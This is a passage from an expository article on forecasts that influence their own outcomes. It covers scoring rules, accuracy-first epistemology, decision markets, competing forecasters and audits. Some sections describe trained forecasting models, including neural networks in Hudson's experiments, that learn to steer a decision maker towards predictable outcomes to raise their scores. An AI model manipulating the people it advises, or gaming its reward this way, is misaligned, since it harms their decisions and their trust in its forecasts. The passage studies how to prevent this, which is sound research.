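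The result describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that traders will reach one. It assumes that they all know f, report at the same time and care only about their scores. Real traders may hold other investments, and one who had bet against the bank's shares would have a reason to push the price up, whatever the scoring rule. The bank run also has equilibria near each of the three accurate forecasts. If everyone expects a price near 0.9, a small trader does best by reporting about 0.9, and the bank probably fails.

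### Where these procedures can fail

None of the procedures can find an accurate forecast when none exists. In the epidemic example, a forecast of up to 0.5 makes a large outbreak certain and a higher one prevents it. Training on observed outcomes pushes the report up when it is at or below 0.5 and down when it is above. The report ends up hovering around 0.5, where it is always wrong by about 0.5. Armstrong's oracle would settle there too, since about half of the past forecasts would have been followed by an outbreak. This is why the proof about that oracle assumes that f is continuous.

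Learning from real outcomes also requires many similar events that respond to reports in the same way. The model has to publish its reports while they are still poor, so a model learning to forecast bank runs would cause some. A forecaster that already understands f can avoid this by searching privately, but the principal then relies on it to hold the outcome fixed as it searches.

Selection outside the training process can reward steering even if each training step does not. Developers often run a hyperparameter search, in which they train a model with many different settings and keep the version with the highest total score. If one version always reports 0.767 in the 0.7 example and another always reports 0.7, the first gets the higher total score in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such a search would favour learning methods that maximise S(p, f(p)) directly. Developers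 could reduce the risk by comparing versions on events that none of them had influenced, or by measuring inaccuracy instead of score.

Finally, the trained model may pursue some other aim on new questions. Oesterheld and colleagues present their account of training as a theoretical model and say that correct incentives on the training examples don't rule this out. Treutlein and Hudson add that a system that holds the outcome fixed may still change the world while finding an accurate forecast. They think the safest oracles would predict only what they can't influence, and they recommend holding the outcome fixed for oracles that do have influence.

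### The same problem in the theory of rational belief

This problem also arises in philosophy, where no principal pays for the forecast. Accuracy-first epistemology holds that beliefs are good fundamentally because they are accurate, and that the rules of rational belief hold because following them serves accuracy. Its defenders measure the accuracy of credences, or degrees of belief, with strictly proper rules such as the quadratic one. Early versions of the theory assumed that having a credence in a proposition doesn't affect whether the proposition is true.

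In 2013, Hilary Greaves dropped the assumption that the outcome stays fixed and described several cases in which pursuing accuracy seems to recommend irrational beliefs. Konek and Levinstein set out three of these cases and responded to them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017).

In the first case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x. This is f(p) = p, the function used at the start of the proof that every strictly proper rule can fail. Every credence matches the chance, but only 0 and 1 have no expected error. In the second case, Alice's boss dislikes confidence, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance, and it also scores best in this case.

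The third case is the hardest for accuracy-first epistemology. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence in the child she sees is x, each of them will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x. If she has credence 1 in the child she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she had credence 0, all ten would certainly come out. She could predict that perfectly, so her total error would be only 1, from being wrong about the child in front of her.

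According to Konek and Levinstein, Greaves concluded that rational belief can't simply be a matter of pursuing good results such as accuracy. They reply that the cases blur the distinction between the act of adopting a credence and the state of having it. They judge the act by whether it makes the world better and the credence by whether it fits the world.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the notes, so changing the world to fit them doesn't make them better as beliefs.

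On this view, a person is irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to judge some other credence more accurate than her own. Her evidence includes what she currently believes and the effects of that belief. This is the stability condition applied to beliefs instead of reports. If Emily took the bribe, she would still see the child, so she ought to judge a credence of 1 more accurate than her credence of 0.

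| Case | Best credence if its effects count | Rational credences with the world held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's jump | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice's promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emily and the visible child | 0 | 1 |

One objection is that Emily's rational credences are less accurate overall than others she could have had, which is odd if the rules of belief exist to secure accuracy. Konek and Levinstein compare her to a man choosing a present for his partner. He could guarantee that she wants his gift by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Finding out what she already wants is less reliable, but it matches the gift to her desire in the right way. They also point out that building a particle collider would make people's beliefs more accurate, yet nobody is an irrational believer for not building one. The second argument seems stronger, because the first assumes that a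 match counts only when the gift is fitted to the desire, or the belief to the world, which is what the critic disputes.

Michael Caie, also writing in 2013, considered sentences whose truth depends on your credence in them by definition rather than causally. Take a sentence that is true exactly if your credence in it is below 0.5. When that dependence is taken into account, a credence of 0.5 in the sentence and 1 in its negation gives the smallest total squared error. The sentence is then false and the error is 0.25, while credences that add up to 1 have an error of at least 0.5. Caie argued from such cases that rational credences can violate the laws of probability.

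If we hold the truth value fixed when comparing credences, no credence in such a sentence is stable. At 0.5 the sentence is false, so 0 would be more accurate, but at 0 the sentence is true. Konek and Levinstein discuss a similar case in which Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence is below 0.5 and certainly won't otherwise. They accept that she is irrational whatever she believes, and argue that similar dilemmas arise in practical life. That may be tolerable in a theory of rationality, but a principal facing the same f still needs a usable forecast and would do better to ask a different question.

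### What a causal decision theorist would report

Holding the outcome fixed resembles causal decision theory but differs from it when the forecast affects the outcome. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its act would cause and ignores mere correlations. The newspaper's forecast causes depositors to withdraw their money, so a causal decision theorist who wanted the highest quadratic score would count that effect and report that a run is certain. Konek and Levinstein likewise find that, under causal decision theory, Emily should take the bribe if she cares only about accuracy.

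Oesterheld and colleagues identify the case in which causal decision theory does lead to accurate reports, which is when the forecaster believes that its report is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. Suppose depositors run their own copy of the newspaper's model and decide whether to withdraw their money before the forecast appears. The withdrawals are then already settled when the newspaper's system chooses its report. A causal decision theorist therefore treats the probability of a run as fixed, and the only reports that still look best to it after it has decided to make them are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An evidential decision theorist, who also counts the correlation, would report 1 in both cases.

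Konek and Levinstein's defence of rational belief therefore doesn't solve the principal's problem, because publishing a forecast is an act. A forecaster may announce that a bank run is certain while privately believing that the announcement makes the probability 0.946. Its belief meets their standard, but it publishes a different number because that number gets a better score.

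## Changing what the forecaster is paid for

A forecaster that publishes whichever number pays best will be accurate only if an accurate forecast pays best. No payment based on one forecast and one outcome ensures this for every influence function. A principal who can't change how the forecaster reasons can still base the payment on more information, such as repeated outcomes or a rival's forecast. But she then has to know or control things that she wouldn't need to with an ordinary scoring rule.

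### Forecasts for each action

If the forecast affects the outcome only through the principal's response to it, she can ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take. An accurate answer then always exists, but the forecaster may have no reason to give it.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. The principal wants an event to happen, such as a project finishing on time. The event has probability 0.5 if she takes action A and 0.25 if she takes action B. She takes whichever action has the higher forecast, and she scores only that forecast, because nobody will find out what would have happened under the other action.

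Under the quadratic score −(p − y)², an honest forecaster leads her to A and expects a score of −0.25. If it instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, she takes B, and the expected score rises to −0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25², or about −0.19. The forecast for B is exactly right, and she never tests the false one for A. The forecaster scores better because B's outcome is easier to predict, but her chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

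*Joint Scoring Rules* describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring report is exactly 70 per cent, which scores −0.13 and leaves these patients without the care. A slightly higher report would get them the care and reduce their risk to 20 per cent, but it would score −0.41. Asking for the risks both with and without extra care doesn't help. Honest answers lead to extra care and score −0.16, but a forecaster that falsely claims extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent scores −0.09, because the patients then go without it and the forecast of 90 per cent is accurate.

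### The impossibility theorem for conditional forecasts

In these examples the forecaster is at least right about the action the principal takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee even that. Their theorem assumes that the forecast influences which action is taken but not the outcome probabilities under each action. It covers every rule for choosing an action based on the forecast that either involves no randomness or gives every action some chance of being chosen.

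The theorem applies to a scoring rule if some false forecast of an easy question scores worse than an accurate forecast of that question but better than an accurate forecast of a hard one. Every strictly proper rule for a two-outcome event meets this condition. Its honest-score curve G can't be flat, so accurate forecasts score higher on some questions than on others, and a small enough error on a higher-scoring question lowers the score by less than that difference.

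In the proof, the easy question arises only under B, and the principal takes B only if the forecaster reports one particular false forecast for it. An honest forecaster therefore always faces the hard question. The false report of 0.4 for both actions, described earlier, raises the forecaster's expected score for the same reason.

Choosing partly at random does not prevent this. In another of their examples, the principal picks an action at random a third of the time. The rest of the time, she takes B if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. If either condition fails, she takes A. Honest forecasts score −0.240, but reporting 0.4 for both actions scores higher, at −0.218.

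Few principals would choose so perversely on purpose. The theorem matters most to someone who doesn't know how the forecast will affect the decision, for example because a committee or another government department makes that decision. A principal who can commit to a particular way of choosing has more options.

### Charging for estimated inaccuracy

A proper score rewards the forecaster for a small error and also for a predictable outcome, and the second reward gives the forecaster a reason to steer the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the error. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty would be (p − q)², where q is the event's actual probability once the forecaster has reported p.

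The principal does not know q, but she can estimate the charge if the same forecast produces several independent outcomes. Let p̂ be the fraction of n outcomes in which the event happens. The charge is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Because p̂ varies by chance around q, the expected value of the first term is the squared error, (p − q)², plus the variance of p̂, q(1 − q)/n. The second term corrects for this variance. Outcomes vary slightly less around their own average than around q, so the expected value of p̂(1 − p̂) is q(1 − q)(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 gives q(1 − q)/n, and subtracting this leaves (p − q)² for any q.

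If the event happens 8 times out of 10 after a forecast of 0.7, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.16/9, or about 0.018. The charge is about −0.008, so the principal pays the forecaster. Some charges have to be negative because an accurate forecaster must pay nothing on average, and bad luck will sometimes make the charge positive.

A payment based on one outcome can't produce this charge, because for a fixed report its expected value is linear in q, while (p − q)² is quadratic. With two independent outcomes, the chance that the event happens both times is q², so a payment that depends on both can have an expected value of (p − q)². For n = 2 the formula simplifies to (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes. The earlier impossibility results assume a payment based on one outcome, so they don't rule this out.

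In the example where 0.7 is accurate and f has a slope of 0.2, the average charge is now 0.0028 for a report of 0.767 and zero for a report of 0.7. Even the uncorrected charge (p̂ − p)² would remove most of the incentive to report inaccurately, because it reduces the weight on the outcome's variance to 1/n. With ten outcomes, the best report is about 0.706.

The principal must be able to repeat the situation under the same forecast, and the outcomes must be independent. Suppose a newspaper publishes one forecast for ten similar banks, but a panic at one always spreads to the rest. Then p̂ is always 0 or 1, so the correction is zero and the charge is the ordinary quadratic score with its sign reversed. The forecaster therefore again has a stake in whether the banks fail.

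The charge also varies a lot. With ten outcomes and an accurate forecast of 0.7, its standard deviation is about 0.031, eleven times the expected cost of reporting 0.767. The variation doesn't matter to a forecaster that cares only about the average, and Boeken and colleagues prove that the method works for any sample size for which the formula is defined. A cautious human expert might object to pay that depends mostly on luck, though with 100 outcomes the standard deviation falls to 0.003.

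No accurate forecast is penalized, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one to another. In the bank run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all do equally well. In the example with actions A and B, the forecaster no longer gains by steering the principal to B, but it loses nothing either, since its forecast for B is accurate. For a false forecast about any action to be penalized, every action must have some chance of being taken.

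The guarantee also assumes that an accurate forecast exists. In the epidemic example, no forecast is accurate, and the forecaster is charged least for reporting exactly 0.5, which makes the outbreak certain.

For quantities such as the number of cases, Boeken and colleagues give a similar charge based on how far the outcomes are from each other and from the forecast. For conditional forecasts, the principal groups the outcomes by the action taken and needs at least two outcomes for each action.

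### Randomising the decision

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who is choosing between two developers and pays experts for improving on the current forecasts. Those forecasts give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. One expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. If he says so, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because he has not improved B's forecast. He does better by claiming that B's chance is below 70 per cent, because the manager then hires A and pays him for improving A's forecast.

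One solution is for the manager to choose an action at random, giving each one some chance, and to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action she takes. If that probability is one in ten, the score is multiplied by ten. The larger weight cancels the lower chance that she takes the action, so the expected payment is the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if she could test every forecast.

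For the actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, honest forecasts have an expected payment of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. Falsely reporting 0.2 for A lowers the expected payment by 0.09, to −0.5275. These expected payments are the same whether the principal takes A nine times in ten or one time in ten, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing her choice.

Chen and colleagues prove that the principal must give every action some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action she will never take, no outcome can show which of them is right, so each can earn what the other would by copying the other's report. At least one of them therefore has no reason to report what he believes.

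The cost increases as the randomness decreases. If she takes an unattractive action one time in a thousand, she must multiply the score by a thousand when she does. Suppose no score exceeds 1 before this adjustment and her budget is 20. Each action then needs a probability of at least 5 per cent. With two actions she can take the better one 95 per cent of the time, but with eight she can take the best one only 65 per cent of the time. With more than 20 actions she can't afford the scheme at all.

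The principal must also know the exact probabilities and be willing to act on the draw. Chen and colleagues say a manager can't credibly promise to sometimes hire the slower developer. For a hospital, acting on the draw would sometimes mean withholding care that it believes will save lives. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that a machine learning developer who uses very small probabilities would need a very large amount of training data. Boeken and colleagues consider it unclear whether a principal who has to estimate the probabilities can do so without bias.

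The guarantee covers one report at a time, so an expert who reports more than once may still mislead the others first and profit by correcting them later.

### Giving the forecaster a share of the gains

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider asking experts for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every action. A principal who always follows the recommendation doesn't need to randomise, provided that the expert shares her goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the expert that goal by selling him shares in the principal's project. If the project is worth 1 when it finishes on time and 0 otherwise, a share is worth 0.5 to him under A and 0.25 under B, so he recommends A.

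The number of shares the forecaster buys shows how much he expects the project to be worth under the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, a payment that never rewards a bad recommendation can't strictly reward him for revealing anything else about the outcome. Suppose two actions are worth the same to the principal on average, but the forecaster earns more from one because he can forecast its outcome in detail. He would then still recommend that action if it were worth slightly less than the other.

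With only two outcomes, she loses nothing from this restriction, because the expected value determines the whole forecast. An ordinary strictly proper rule can then work if the principal always takes the action with the higher probability. Take the quadratic score −(p − y)² and add a free share that pays 1 if the event happens. An honest forecast of q then has an expected payment of q², which is 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B. The forecaster therefore wants her to take A and wants to forecast it accurately. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the way she chooses is fixed here. It is also consistent with Othman and Sandholm's own impossibility result, which is about rules that treat the event and its absence alike.

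With more outcomes, Boeken and colleagues pay the forecaster a share of the decision maker's gains plus a small proper score. They scale both the gains and the score to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply the score by a number smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. If the forecaster steers her to a worse action, it always loses more from its share than it can gain from the score. It therefore recommends the best action and gives an accurate forecast for it, though not necessarily for the others.

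She has to know that minimum difference in advance. Suppose a risky action gives her 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe one always gives 0.48. If she adds 0.2 times a quadratic score to the forecaster's reward, the risky action is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 to the forecaster and the safe one 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, so the forecaster steers her to the safe one. With a weight of 0.01, it would recommend the risky one, but its reward for accuracy would be very small. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a known difference is plausible for high-risk, high-reward decisions such as a dangerous operation.

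Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when several experts each have private information, in general none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails. A firm that consults them about its strategy therefore can't let them bet against its shares, as traders in a prediction market could. Nor can it pay them according to how much their information changed its decision. An expert whose information turns out useless may have to receive as much as one whose information completely changed the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing the size of each expert's stake on how much the firm would have paid for that expert's information beforehand.

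All these payments require the principal to put a value on every outcome and measure it afterwards. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that people struggle to specify everything they care about, and that some outcomes may change what the principal values or her ability to report it. A forecaster with shares in her reported satisfaction would have a reason to influence the report.

### Making forecasters compete

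In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes a payment that doesn't require the principal to reveal her preferences. The principal asks two or more forecasters for the probabilities of the outcomes under every action, takes an action, and observes the outcome. Each forecaster's payment is its own score for that action under a strictly proper rule, minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero.

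If all the forecasters are accurate, each receives zero whichever action the decision maker takes, so none gains by steering her toward an easy question. The expected payment for accurate forecasts is therefore the same at every probability, which no useful scoring rule for a single forecaster can achieve. The rival's forecast also serves the same purpose as the repeated outcomes that Boeken and colleagues use. If the rival is accurate, subtracting its quadratic score from the forecaster's leaves an expected payment of −(p − q)², which penalizes only inaccuracy.

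How she combines the forecasts also matters. In Hudson's main theorem, she considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action whose forecast she likes best. The table shows this rule applied to the actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25.

| First forecaster reports (A, B) | Second forecaster reports (A, B) | Action taken | First forecaster's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
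| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | −0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | A | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | B | −0.1225 |

If both forecasters understate how good A is, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth, because one favourable forecast is enough to make the principal take A. If one overstates how good B is, she takes B, and the other forecaster wins by forecasting B accurately. So neither lie can be part of an equilibrium, in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that honest reporting is always an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the principal takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth and receives accurate forecasts for that action.

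Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, within limits. If a forecaster makes a bad enough error about B, its rival can exaggerate B's chances to get the principal to take it, and profit from the comparison. With these numbers, a forecast of 0 for B is still possible under the quadratic rule, but the logarithmic rule rules out anything below about 0.08.

A principal who receives conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the less favourable ones. Hudson shows that the principal can average them if there are two forecasters and her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, which holds for anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more forecasters, all of them might understate how good the best action is, and no single forecaster could then move the average enough to change her choice. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* solves this by leaving out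 one randomly chosen forecaster with a small probability.

The decision maker can also get accurate forecasts for actions she might take but doesn't, by choosing partly at random. She can give zero probability to any action she would refuse to take if she knew the truth, which the scheme of Chen and colleagues doesn't allow.

The list of actions has to be detailed enough to cover every choice the forecast could influence. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit may still let the forecast influence what she orders there. She can handle a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the best action, so finding the best of 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons.

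### Why the scores must add up to zero

Hudson's uniqueness theorem concerns symmetric rules, which treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike. For such a rule to work with some method of choosing an action, whatever the principal's preferences, it must pay each forecaster its own strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores. The rule may add only an amount that depends solely on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that AI developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident and would have to build them in deliberately. The theorem does not rule out paying forecasters a share of the principal's gains, which treats good and bad outcomes differently, or charging them based on repeated outcomes.

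The theorems depend on the assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities under every action. Suppose the probability is 0.5 under A and 0.45 under B, and the rival is right about A but thinks the probability under B is 0.2. A better-informed forecaster that reports honestly earns nothing, because the principal takes A and both forecasters are right about it. If it instead reports 0.51 for B, she takes B, and it earns 0.25² − 0.06² = 0.059. The forecaster gains by leading her to the worse action because it knows more than its rival about that action, much as the expert in the example of the two developers wanted the manager to hire the one he knew more about.

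Hudson considers unequal information the main theoretical gap, though a less serious one when both forecasters are part of the same model. But such forecasters may also share mistakes, which competition between them wouldn't expose. The forecasters must also care only about their payments. If both wanted the principal to take B for some other reason, they could each report 0.2 for A and give up only the 0.09 they could have won by telling the truth.

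The scheme removes only the influence that forecasts have through the principal's choice of action. If depositors read the forecasts and withdraw their money whatever the central bank does, the probabilities under each action still depend on the reports, and Hudson's theorems don't apply.

### Experiments with competing forecasters

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A neural network with random weights determined the true probabilities of the outcomes from the context and the action. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences could choose any action, but was more likely to choose those that the forecasts made look better. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score and deliberately included each forecast's effect on her choice in the training calculation,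 so that an ordinary model would learn to steer her.

The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, which tested forecasters that disagree, it competed against a slightly different version of itself, made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

Models with ordinary training became the most accurate about the action that the principal took, because they steered her towards predictable actions. Their average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the principal's gains stopped growing. Under both forms of competition, accuracy and her gains kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

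Steering is self-reinforcing during ordinary training. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more the model gains by discouraging that action, and training also works against any improvement that would make the principal more likely to take the action.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as leaving the forecast's effect on the choice out of the training calculation. This agrees with the algebra, because two identical forecasts always receive the same score. A model therefore gains nothing from a small change in the principal's choice, and only the incentive for accuracy remains. A developer who controls the training could get the same result by holding the outcome fixed.

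Competition between two slightly different versions reduced steering faster and further than removing the effect from the calculation, and the principal gained more. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the two forms of competition was not. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the principal takes the action in question. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, sampled more than two forecasters or first trained the models on historical data. All these results come from one toy environment, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings, especially with real data.

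### A flat fee and an audit

A principal with only one forecaster and one outcome might give up on scoring the outcome and check the forecaster instead, using the flat fee and audits that Chan proposes. The forecaster's expected payment is

k − cD(p, q),

where k is the fee, c is the cost of failing the audit and D(p, q) is the probability of failing, which grows as the report p moves away from the true probability q. The fee persuades a human expert to take the job, and any c above zero is enough to make reporting q pay best.

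Chan describes investigations such as subpoenaing a bank's documents after the bank misstates an important economic figure. The documents can show that an expert believed one thing and published another. Such investigations are less useful against an expert who kept no record.

The scheme still assumes that the auditor knows q. Otherwise, as Chan points out, a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. But an auditor who could work out q without the forecaster could give it to the principal, who would then not need the forecaster.

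The audit must also use the right probability. Chan's q is the event's probability before the forecast, so an expert can pass the audit with a number that is wrong once readers see it. To reward accuracy, the auditor would have to compare the report with the event's probability after the forecast, which requires knowing how people react to the report. If similar events recur under the same forecast, the charge that Boeken and colleagues propose makes this comparison using only the outcomes, but the auditor has only one outcome after a single bank run.
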